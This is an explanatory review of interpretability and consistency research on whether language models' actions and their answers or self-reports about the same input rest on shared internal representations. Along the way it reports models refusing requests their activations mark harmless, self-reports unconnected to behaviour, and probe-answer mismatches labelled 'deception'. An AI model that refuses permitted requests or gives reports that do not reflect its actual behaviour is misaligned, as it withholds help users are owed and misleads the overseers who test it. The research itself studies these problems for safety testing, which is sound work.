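# Do a model's actions and its answers about the same input share representations?

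## What it means for an action and an answer to share a representation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it first on a vast amount of writing and then on examples of the behaviour they want. It can then hold a conversation, follow instructions, refuse some requests and operate other software. The model acts on an input when it fulfils or refuses a request, chooses an option or solves a problem. It can also answer questions about the input or about what it did with it. Both the actions and the answers are text.

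Suppose a user writes "I've lost the key to my garden shed, how do I get the padlock open?" and the model refuses. In a second conversation, the user sends the same message with "Could answering this cause harm?" added at the end, and the model replies that the risk is negligible. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model can refuse a request that its internal activity marks as harmless.

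A model's refusal and its answer to a question about the same input share a representation if both depend on the same internal state. This matters because much of safety testing consists of asking models questions and treating the answers as evidence. Asking is an easy way to find out how a model will behave if both outputs depend on one state, but if they depend on separate states, the answers could be consistent and well put and still be almost useless as a guide to behaviour.

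Here, an *action* is anything a model does with an input other than answer questions about it, such as refusing, making a choice, solving a problem or calling an external tool. An *answer* or *report* is what the model says when asked about the input. A *representation* is a pattern in the model's internal activity that carries a piece of information and that later computation can use.

### Inside the model

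A model takes in text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand, and passes these lists through a few dozen layers. In each layer, attention brings information to each position from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes the information at that position. Both add their results to the position's existing list, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, describes it as the sum of all contributions up to a given layer. Its values at any one layer are called activations. The final layer's list at the last position of the prompt determines a probability for every possible next token. The model selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

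Much of the research in this area treats a concept as a direction in activation space and usually finds that direction by subtraction. To get a "refusal direction", *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) took 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, recorded the activations at each prompt's last token, subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, and scaled the difference to length one.

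Suppose each position had three numbers instead of several thousand, and that the harmful prompts averaged (4, 5, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a new prompt has activations *h* = (3, 4, 5), multiplying *h* and *r* entry by entry and adding the results gives a score of 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5.0. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so the new prompt falls on the harmful side of the midpoint, 3.9. This scoring method is about the simplest kind of *probe*. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scores texts this way, using the dot product of a direction and the last token's state. Other probes fit the direction by logistic regression.

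Next, suppose researchers build a second direction from a different contrast: cases where the model, when asked, calls a request harmful, against cases where it calls a request harmless. It comes out as *q* = (0, 0.6, 0.8). For vectors of length one, the cosine of the angle between them is again the sum of products, here 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. (With 4,096 numbers per position, the cosine of two random directions typically lies within a couple of hundredths of zero, so 0.48 would be a lot of overlap in a real model.)

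*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 5*r* turns *h* into (6, 8, 5), which doubles the score along *r* to 10 and also raises the score along *q* from 6.4 to 8.8. *Ablation* removes a direction. Subtracting 5*r* from the original *h* leaves (0, 0, 5), which scores zero along *r* and 4.0 along *q*. If the two directions were at right angles, neither operation would change the *q* score. So if refusals depended on *r* and harm judgments on *q*, an intervention on one would also affect the other, in proportion to the cosine between *r* and *q*.

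A small cosine between two directions indicates that they are separate only at the layer where it is measured. Even perpendicular directions can still affect the same computation in later layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a direction in two ways. The first subtracts it from the steering vector before adding that vector to the model, which tests for overlap between the directions. The second subtracts it from the model's activations at every layer and position, which also detects a dependence that forms only in later layers. This second method is much less selective, since the model may need those components to produce any answer at all.

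A well-known weakness of probes is that they show that information is present, not that the model uses it. They can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, using examples balanced by the true count. A word must be fairly long for a letter to occur three times in it, so word length alone predicted the count correctly 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common count. A probe that seemed to detect the letter count could therefore have been detecting word length.

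*Patching* gives more direct evidence of causes. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy activations from one run into the same place in the other, and see whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the information responsible for the change was at that place or passed through it. Repeating this for each component can isolate a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. If an action and an answer use the same circuit, they share processing as well as information, which is a much stronger form of sharing than a shared direction.

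### Where the question stands in the text

Almost all the models in this literature process text from left to right, so attention at each position reaches only that position and earlier ones. A question that comes after an input therefore doesn't change the activations at the input's own tokens. In the shed example, as long as the text before the message is identical, the vectors over "padlock" are the same in the conversation that ends in a refusal and in the one that ends in a harm judgment. Only later positions can differ, in what information they take from those vectors and how they use it. A shared representation of the request is therefore guaranteed in this arrangement, and we learn little from finding one. The interesting comparison is at the end of the prompt, where the model forms the two outputs.

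Acharya and colleagues measured both places, for spelling. In 16 open-weight models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they probed a word's own tokens in a sentence that asked nothing, and then probed the position where the model was about to answer a question about the word. The word's tokens carried its first letter, last letter and most frequent letter in all 16 models, and about 70% of that signal was already there in the initial lookup, before any layer had run. The question then added a second signal at the answer position, mainly in the later half of the layers, and this one grew with model size. For the last letter, the answer position of the smallest Qwen3 model was harder to read than the word itself (0.257 above baseline accuracy, against 0.307), while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it was easier (0.434 against 0.344). Word length behaved differently again. A linear probe could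 barely read it from the word's tokens beyond what the word's letters gave away, yet could read it clearly at the answer position when the prompt asked for it and included three worked examples. An answer can thus rest on something that has no readable form until someone asks. (What produces the late signal is open. It could be new computation, or old information in a format that a linear probe handles better.)

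When the question comes before the input, the input's activations are no longer guaranteed to stay the same, because the tokens of "padlock" can now attend to "Could the following request cause harm?" The evidence on how much they change is mixed. Acharya and colleagues found that putting a question ahead of the word made its last letter slightly easier to read in all 16 models, which looks like anticipation. But in a preregistered follow-up, changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word" had a similar effect, and the question added nothing measurable beyond that.

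In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on reading-comprehension items with four options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options, about the same as with no passage at all. The models could still recall the options, but accuracy fell because they had processed the options' tokens before the passage, and later tokens can attend to those states but cannot change them. Models with bidirectional attention showed almost no gap. Ok and Lee also ran each item in both orders and patched the options' activations from the middle-to-late layers of the passage-first run into the passage-last run. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average, so part of the loss came from those activations.

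The two results are reasonably consistent. The last letter of "cat" is the same whatever the question, so there is little reason for an earlier question to change how the model encodes the word, whereas whether an option is correct depends entirely on the passage. Harmfulness and risk presumably fall somewhere between these cases. If an experiment puts its question first, researchers can't assume that the model represented the input the same way in both conditions.

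Researchers can also ask a model about its choices in a separate conversation. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose things such as hotels on behalf of fictional characters. They then asked it, in a fresh context that contained no decision, how heavily it had weighted price, noise and other factors "while making your decision". They used a fresh context so that the model could not look up its past choices. But the two prompts open with different instructions, so the hotel descriptions follow different text in each and may not produce the same activations.

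Asking after the action, in the same conversation, has the opposite problem, because a model that has just refused can read its own refusal and conclude that the request was probably harmful. Anyone else with the transcript could conclude the same. Kocielnik and colleagues keep their questionnaire and their behavioural task apart because an earlier answer may prime the later behaviour. They also cite earlier work in which models' stated intentions matched their behaviour only within a single session.

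A model questioned about its earlier output can use the activations behind that text as well as the text itself, because its attention reaches both. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and then forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations over the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no such effect. The transcript was the same with or without the vector, so the answer must have drawn on the earlier activations.

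The artificial vector helps show whether a later answer depends on states from the time of the action or on the model working the matter out again from the text. This is hard to tell without an intervention like Lindsey's, because the text and weights determine an unmodified model's activations over a transcript, so a second copy of the model that read the same transcript would reproduce them exactly.

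### Three explanations of a mismatch

In the shed example, the model refused the request and then called it harmless. Kocielnik and colleagues describe three explanations that fit this kind of evidence. The two outputs may come from different representations. They may come from one representation that the model reads out differently for each purpose. Or the mismatch may be an artefact of elicitation, because the two prompts never put the model into comparable states.

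All three accounts can produce the same transcript, in which the model refuses a request but says it isn't harmful, as some made-up scores illustrate. On the first account, the refusal depends on a score that reacts to phrases like "padlock open", which is 5, and the harm judgment depends on a different score, which is near zero. On the second, both depend on a single harm score of 5, but the model refuses anything above 3 and only calls something harmful above 7. Training that errs on the side of refusing could easily produce this difference in thresholds. On the third, both depend on one score with one threshold of 3, but the wording around the harm question lowers the score from 5 to 2.

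Testing more prompts helps somewhat. A single score with two cut-offs can produce requests that the model refuses but calls harmless, or requests that it fulfils but calls harmful, but not both. Finding both kinds would therefore count against the second account in its pure form. But a single score could produce both if wording had a modest effect on it, and the outputs don't show how large that effect is. Agreement is no more informative, because two unconnected representations will agree as long as both have been trained to track the same thing.

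Interventions can give better evidence because they change the model's activations directly. Steering adds the same vector, at the same strength, whether the model is acting or answering. If one vector changes the refusals but leaves the harm judgments nearly unchanged, the result is a *dissociation*. If another vector does the reverse, it is a *double dissociation*. Patching is especially relevant to the third account. Researchers can copy the request's activations from the run where the model refuses into the run where it is asked about harm. If the answer changes to "harmful", the wording had altered the state. If the answer doesn't change, the cause lies elsewhere.

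Yes-or-no outputs can make one shared representation look like two. Suppose a single score of 5 controls both outputs, with cut-offs at 3 for refusal and 7 for the harm judgment. Lowering the score to 2 removes the refusal but leaves the harm judgment unchanged, while raising it to 8 flips the harm judgment but leaves the refusal unchanged. This looks like a double dissociation, even though both outputs depend on the same representation. Measuring graded quantities helps avoid this mistake. Kocielnik and colleagues record the probabilities of the possible answers, where a shared score should shift both outputs at least a little, unless one of them is already near its floor or ceiling. They also compare each vector with eight random vectors per model at the same strength, and count an effect only if it lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. Without such a baseline,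 a small shift means very little, because pushing a network hard enough in any direction changes something.

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

The harm question is about the request, but other questions are about the model, such as why it refused, whether it likes risk, or how it got its result. A report about the model is *accurate* if it matches what the model does. It is *grounded* if the state or process it describes also causes the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model correctly describing itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey also requires that the state influence the report inside the model, which excludes a model that works out its own state by reading what it has just written.

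Atkinson and colleagues use the term "correct confabulator" for a model whose reports are true but produced by a process unconnected to the behaviour they describe. Such a model is a problem for experimenters because it can pass tests that look causal. Suppose researchers train a model to make risky choices, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The report changed along with the behaviour, but the training may have instilled the habit and the self-description separately, with no link between them. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They compare it to a person who correctly says "I'm probably using the availability heuristic" because they have read in a popular psychology book that people generally do.

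Morris and Plunkett argue that the origin of a correct report matters because a stored self-description holds only where training happened to make it true. In unfamiliar situations, which safety testers worry about most, the model's behaviour may change while the stored description stays the same. A report that depends on the model's actual state has at least a chance of changing with the behaviour.

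Bypassing is hard to rule out. Morris and Plunkett first thought that one kind of experiment did so. In it, Lindsey adds a concept to the model's activations and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. A vector for "all caps" has nothing to do with injection, so it seemed that it could produce a "yes" only through detection. A commenter replied that the vector might simply incline the model to bring the concept up, and that saying "yes, I notice something" lets it do so. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model would get to talk about a concept whether it said yes or no. The detection rate was 18% over 50 trials, close to the roughly 20% of the original version. That weakens the objection a good deal, though the commenter still thought some subtler bypass was possible.

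If a decision and the report about it both depend on the same state, then changing that state changes both, and the report is grounded at least in that respect. Atkinson and colleagues base a test on this idea, checking whether the same weights matter for both tasks. The padlock answer, by contrast, describes the request and not the model, so it can be correct about padlocks regardless of what caused the refusal.

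Psychologists studied both problems long before language models existed. Goodale and Milner (1992), in *Separate visual pathways for perception and action*, proposed that the brain's ventral processing stream identifies objects, while its dorsal stream guides movements towards them. A patient known as DF, who could not tell objects apart by shape or orientation, still turned her wrist correctly to post a card through a slot. However, Whitwell and Buckingham, in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, discuss a re-examination of her grasping that led Thomas Schenk to reject the original interpretation. On self-report, the standard reference is Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment they review, people given a flimsy reason to accept a second round of electric shocks learned faster and showed weaker skin responses than people given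 a good reason, but did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour from general theories about what causes what, and that even their correct explanations are right only "incidentally". According to an essay on what introspection research on language models is missing, the decisive control was to have outside observers guess the subjects' explanations, which they did as well as the subjects themselves. Later work has softened the conclusion somewhat, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes that work to show that people may be able to report information that figured in their thinking even when they have no access to the process that used it.

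## Writing an answer and then judging it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) started from this example and was the first to systematically measure how often language models reject their own answers.

The test uses the same model as generator and validator. The model first receives a generator query, such as a request for the result of 89541 − 9374, and writes a generator response, here 80167. In a separate prompt, it then receives a validator query about whether that result is correct, and its verdict is the validator response. The first response is an action, and the second is an answer about that action. *Generator-validator consistency* is the share of cases in which the two match.

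The obvious way to score this is to count a case as consistent whenever the validator says "correct". But a model that calls everything correct would then score 100%. Li and colleagues prevent this by randomising one side of the test. In some tasks, the generator has to write either a correct answer (*r* = 1) or a deliberately wrong one (*r* = −1), and the validator says "True" (*v* = 1) or "False" (*v* = −1). The score for one case is

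*c* = **1**[*r* = *v*],

which is 1 if *r* and *v* match and 0 if they don't. A model that always says "True" now matches only half of the time. In the other tasks, the validator picks between two options in random order, so always picking A also scores 50%.

| Task | What the model writes | What it then judges | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A correct or wrong answer to an addition or subtraction | Whether the answer is correct | 75.6% | 53.9% |
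| Plan arithmetic | An equation with one number changed so that it hits, or misses, a target | Whether the equation holds | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or harmful reply to a harmful question | Whether the reply is harmful | – | 51.6% |
| Prompt prioritisation | A text in character for a persona, on a task that conflicts with the persona's beliefs | Which of two personas wrote it | 52.0% | 49.0% |
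| Question answering | One correct and one misleading answer | Which one is correct | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Style transfer | A rewrite that is, for example, more humorous | Whether the original or the rewrite is more humorous | 94.3% | 74.6% |

GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, averaged 75.8% on five tasks. GPT-3.5 did slightly better at 79.1%, and the open model Alpaca-30B averaged 59.9%. Li and colleagues left out GPT-4's harmful-question score because the GPT models gave the same stock reply to every question.

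An inconsistent case doesn't show which response was at fault. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate for gun control. It wrote that "the right to bear arms is critical", and then judged that a supporter of the Second Amendment was the more likely author. The judgment was sensible, but the model had failed to stay in character when writing, so the score partly measures how well models follow instructions.

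### How much agreement to expect by chance

Suppose a model solves 90% of problems correctly and judges solutions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors in solving and judging are unrelated. Out of 100 problems, it writes 90 correct solutions and endorses 81 of them, then endorses one of its 10 wrong solutions. It therefore endorses its own work 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Agreement rises with accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives 90.5% for two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time. By the same formula, two unrelated processes would produce GPT-4's 76% if each were right about 86% of the time.

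Li and colleagues' figures for Alpaca-30B on plan arithmetic allow a rough check of whether independent errors could explain its consistency. The model solved 44% of these problems and judged 97% of equations correctly. If it always wrote a wrong equation when asked for one, it did as asked in about 72% of cases, averaging 44% and 100%. Independent errors would then give 0.72 × 0.97 + 0.28 × 0.03, or about 71% consistency. The measured value, with step-by-step reasoning, was 71.2%, so this score is no evidence that the generator and the validator shared anything beyond fairly good accuracy.

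A standard correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a version of it to compare models. In the 90% example, an observed agreement of 91% would give (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between unrelated errors (0) and identical ones (1).

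Even a high corrected score wouldn't establish a shared process. Two separate networks, which share no activations, can fail on the same problems because some problems are harder than others and because training data can contain the same mistake many times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial overlap between the errors of different models, and more overlap between accurate ones.

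Training for consistency has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues had Alpaca-30B write and judge answers, discarded the inconsistent pairs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without labels showing which answers were correct. Average consistency rose from 65% (a baseline that includes step-by-step reasoning on the arithmetic tasks) to 86% after one round and 94% after three. When they trained on the unfiltered pairs instead, consistency was 63%. The filtered training also improved consistency on writing styles and question types that were not in the training data.

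Accuracy improved too, by 14% on average for the generator and 6.5% for the validator, probably because pairs in which both roles agree are more often correct, so the filter removes errors. But on plan arithmetic, the generator's accuracy rose from 44% to 63% after the first round and then fell to 48% after the third, while consistency climbed to 97%. The training only requires the outputs to match, so it may have taught each role the same answers separately.

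### When answers and truth probes disagree

A disagreement may not be a sign of two separate representations, even when a probe of the model's activations gets the right answer and the model gives the wrong one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this kind of mismatch in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For example, when asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a linear probe of its last layer classifies "yes" as incorrect. Some researchers had described such cases as lying.

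Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the answer by how confident each was. They call a case "deception" (the quotation marks are theirs) when the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong, and confabulation when the answer is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe and the answer do well on different questions.

On two of the three datasets, confident contradictions were rare, and the answer was right and the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The third dataset, CREAK, which contains true and false factual claims, had a significant number of "deception" cases but also many probe errors. The probes' main advantage was calibration, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

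Some of the gap also arose because the probes, unlike the models, had learned from labelled examples of correct and incorrect answers. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the remaining dataset.

Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities beat using either alone in four of six cases, which suggests that the two draw on partly separate information. On science questions, GPT-J scored 84.1%, its probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute most mismatches to "different prediction pathways". However, the probe used activations from after a proposed answer, while the model's own answer came from the activations before it, so the two tasks were somewhat different.

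A more recent experiment traces a large mismatch to a single number. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 candidate conclusions with the premises they were supposed to follow from. Half did follow. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the probability that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

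Most of what looks like hidden knowledge here was already in the model's output. The margin between its scores for "YES" and "NO" as the next token ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. All 1,200 margins were above zero, so "YES" always scored higher. Villuri and colleagues raised the cut-off from zero to about 2.93, which they fitted on different logical structures from the ones they tested, and accuracy rose to 81% without using the activations. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it lowered the margins and largely kept their order.

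In this case, a single verdict with a badly placed threshold explains most of the difference between the probe and the answer. Larger models had other problems. When Qwen3-4B had to reply "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The margin almost always ranked valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round, so the output contained almost all the information needed to answer correctly. In free text, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.8%, against 93.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, partly because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

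Villuri and colleagues suggest comparing the probe with the margin before concluding that a model hides something. If both separate the cases, the problem is probably the threshold. If only the probe does, the output misses information that the activations contain. If neither does, there may be nothing to find. Neither did when the same small model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid (0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the margin).

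Their probe slightly outperformed the margin, so not all the information it read reached the output. But they didn't intervene on the activations, and some of the probe's success on the logic task came from how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe still reached 0.82 without the premises.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives better evidence for two signals. It describes two probes, one trained to find the correct option and the other to find the option the model would choose. Both worked, the second often with more than 90% accuracy, and they picked different options often enough to show a clear gap. But a model with one representation of the facts and a bias added on top, such as a preference for option A, would also produce two readable signals.

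### Correct answers that a model rarely writes

Judging also differs from writing in that a model can judge several answers correct, but has to divide its probability among them when it writes one. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares judging and writing over many candidate answers, not only the one the model would write. The small model Gemma-2-2B classified poodles as mammals, but "mammal" was an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, "fruit" was its most likely continuation, but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

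The olive case is a real contradiction. The poodle case may not be, since "dog" is a more natural thing to write. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this. Let *G* be the probability that the model writes an answer when asked for a correct one, *G*′ the probability that it writes the same answer when asked for an incorrect one, and *V* the probability that it judges the answer correct. For an idealised consistent agent, they derive

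*V* / (1 − *V*) = (*G* / *G*′) × *r*.

Here *r* measures how readily the agent picks that answer when it needs a wrong answer and believes this one is wrong, relative to when it needs a right answer and believes this one is right. It is unrelated to the *r* in Li and colleagues' formula. If the agent is equally drawn to common words in both situations, *r* is about 1.

Asked "What's an example of a noble gas?", a model might write "helium" with probability 0.4, "hydrogen" with 0.004 and "oganesson" with 0.0004 (these numbers are invented). The wrong answer, hydrogen, is then ten times as likely as the correct answer oganesson. Asked for a wrong answer instead, the model writes the same three with probabilities 0.01, 0.1 and 0.00001. Dividing the first set of probabilities by the second gives 40 for helium, 0.04 for hydrogen and 40 for oganesson. A validator that called both noble gases correct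 with about 98% confidence would agree with this generator exactly, although the raw probabilities suggest a large gap between them.

The correction had a similar but less clean effect on real models. Before any training, it raised the correlation between Gemma-2-9B's generator and validator scores on naming members of a category from 0.32 to 0.48. On programming problems, it raised Gemma-4-31B's correlation from 0.34 to 0.39, while a correction that takes less compute, based on how likely the text is without any question, lowered it to 0.22. So word frequency accounted for some of the gap in earlier measurements, but a gap remains after the correction.

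Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to make the corrected generator scores rank answers in the same order as the validator. On the programming problems, the correlation reached 0.76, compared with 0.49 for a version of Li and colleagues' consistency training, and the validator's accuracy did not fall. These results come from fixed sets of candidate answers, so they don't show whether the answers a model would actually give improve.

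After a model is trained on new facts, the answers it writes can again differ from the answers it accepts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. After later training on a different answer, they wrote the new one but still accepted both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of this. When asked whether a song held a certain chart position in a given week, they were worse at rejecting the song that held it in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten.

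The same training changed what the models wrote but left their acceptance of the old answer nearly intact. This is close to a dissociation, but a single store of associations could explain it. If the old answer has a strength of 5 and the new one has a strength of 9 after training, a generator that writes the strongest answer switches completely to the new one, while a validator that accepts anything above 3 accepts both.

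### Self-consistency and medical mistakes

Companies increasingly use models to check code, advice and data that the models themselves produced, so consistency between a model's answers and its later judgments of them seems desirable. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran 12 tests on 491 concepts, for 3,951 cases in total. In one test, the model must rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then solve it. In others, the model is asked to write an explanation with a particular flaw, or examples of a concept, and then to judge whether what it wrote fits the description.

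The scores are corrected for guessing, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, models scored 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples of a concept, but only 0.40 on "none of the above". They scored slightly below chance (−0.08) when they had to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then say whether the explanation was incomplete.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested whether these scores predicted how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a collection confirmed by physicians. More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after an adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions. The estimated coefficient was 1.116, so a model with a self-consistency score 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single model, the coefficient fell to 0.147, which is not distinguishable from zero, so a model's consistency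 on a concept didn't predict whether it would make mistakes on that concept.

The evidence that consistency itself causes mistakes is therefore weak. The association comes from comparing ten models that also differ in many other ways, and it shrinks considerably without the incomplete-explanation test. Also, "yes" is the consistent verdict in all four tests of explanations, so a model that always says yes would score a perfect 1. The correction for guessing doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that a guesser says yes half the time. Li and colleagues had tried to design their way around this problem, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated self-consistency from a tendency to agree.

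That tendency can depend on whose answer it is. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found a strong bias towards "yes" when a model checked its own answers, but when the researchers presented wrong answers as another candidate's, the model replaced even the most plausible ones 75% of the time. The paper also found that activations recorded just after an answer predicted whether the model would later endorse it better than the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence together. This suggests that the verdict depends on something already present when the model finishes writing, though a probe alone can't establish that the model uses it. For arithmetic, researchers can test this more directly by tracing the circuits that check a sum.

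## Adding two numbers, checking the sum and explaining the method

Small language models can add 5 and 8 correctly and still accept a solution in which the sum is 16. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues found this in four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters (*The Validation Gap*, 2025). They then looked inside the models for the cause, which Li and colleagues' consistency benchmark can't reveal because it compares only outputs.

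Each test item is a short word problem with a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The text ends with "The above reasoning is", so the model's next word is its verdict. The two numbers added are always single digits with a two-digit sum, and any wrong number lies between 10 and 19. Every faulty solution is paired with a correct version that has the same wording, and a model gets credit only if it rejects the faulty version and accepts the correct one. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always answering "valid" would score zero.

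| Model | Error in the equation only | Error in the final number only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models predicted the right sum every time when they had to complete the equation themselves. The Qwen model with extra mathematical training was almost perfect at catching an error in one place, but the worst at catching the same error when it appeared in two. An error in one place makes the two numbers in the solution disagree, which a model can detect without adding anything, so testing only single errors would have overstated how reliably this model checks sums.

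### Finding the connections behind a verdict

Bertolazzi and colleagues used *edge attribution patching* to estimate the effect of patching each connection from the faulty solution into its correct twin. The method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to cover all the connections. Patching each one separately would take far too many runs, because Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 connections at every token position.

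They first run the model on both versions and record what each component outputs. Then they work backwards from the verdict on the correct version, calculating how much the gap between the scores for "valid" and "invalid" would change if the input to each component changed slightly. This rate of change, or slope, is the gradient, which training also uses. Multiplying the slope by the actual difference between the two runs gives the estimated effect on the gap. If a connection carries a value of 2 for the correct version and 5 for the faulty one, and the slope is 0.4, the estimate is (5 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.2. Real connections carry long lists of numbers, so the method adds up many such products. It assumes that the slope stays the same from 2 to 5, which is often only roughly true.

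Bertolazzi and colleagues ranked the connections by the size of these estimates and tested whether the top 100 could reproduce the full model's verdicts on their own. If not, they added 20 more at a time until the circuit recovered 99% to 101% of the gap between the scores. They did this separately for eight differently worded templates. For each template, between 100 and 900 connections were enough, less than 0.1% of the total.

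In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 53 connections appeared in all eight circuits for errors in the final number. Of these, 49 also belonged to the circuit for errors in the equation, so the model seems to detect both kinds of error in much the same way. Most of the connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number.

### Heads that match digits

The circuits contain several attention heads, the units within a layer that determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones. Qwen-2.5-1.5B splits numbers into digits, and one head in layer 12 of 28 links the digits of the final number to those of the equation's result. When the two numbers are 16 and 13, attention is strong between the first digits, which match, and weak between the second digits, which don't. When both numbers are 13 or both are 16, attention is strong for both pairs of digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues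 call such heads *consistency heads* and found them in all four models, along with some heads that instead respond to digits that differ.

A repeated error therefore produces the same pattern in these heads as a correct solution. To test whether the heads control the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on repeated errors, but gave six consistency heads the attention patterns from prompts where only the equation was wrong. Accuracy rose substantially, and the other models responded similarly. Six randomly chosen heads served as a control. The researchers also multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model, which made the intervention stronger than plain patching. The heads can therefore determine the verdict when their signal is amplified, which is slightly weaker than showing that they do so at normal strength.

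### Why the sum arrives too late

By the time a model reaches "16 apples", it has already processed "5 + 8 =" through every layer, and its top layers have computed 13. The check doesn't use this result because an attention head in layer 12 can only read other positions as they are on entering layer 12. If 13 forms around layer 20, no head in layer 12 can read it, at that position or any later one. The head can still read the digits printed in the text.

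Bertolazzi and colleagues found this order when they identified a second set of circuits, which compute the sum and are mostly in higher layers than the circuits that check it. They also trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the activations while the model processed solutions with a repeated error. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. In Phi-3-Mini, the middle layers already carried a good deal of information about the sum. Phi-3-Mini was also the best at catching repeated errors, as one would expect if timing is the problem. However, the probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of the mathematical Qwen model, which caught almost no repeated errors.

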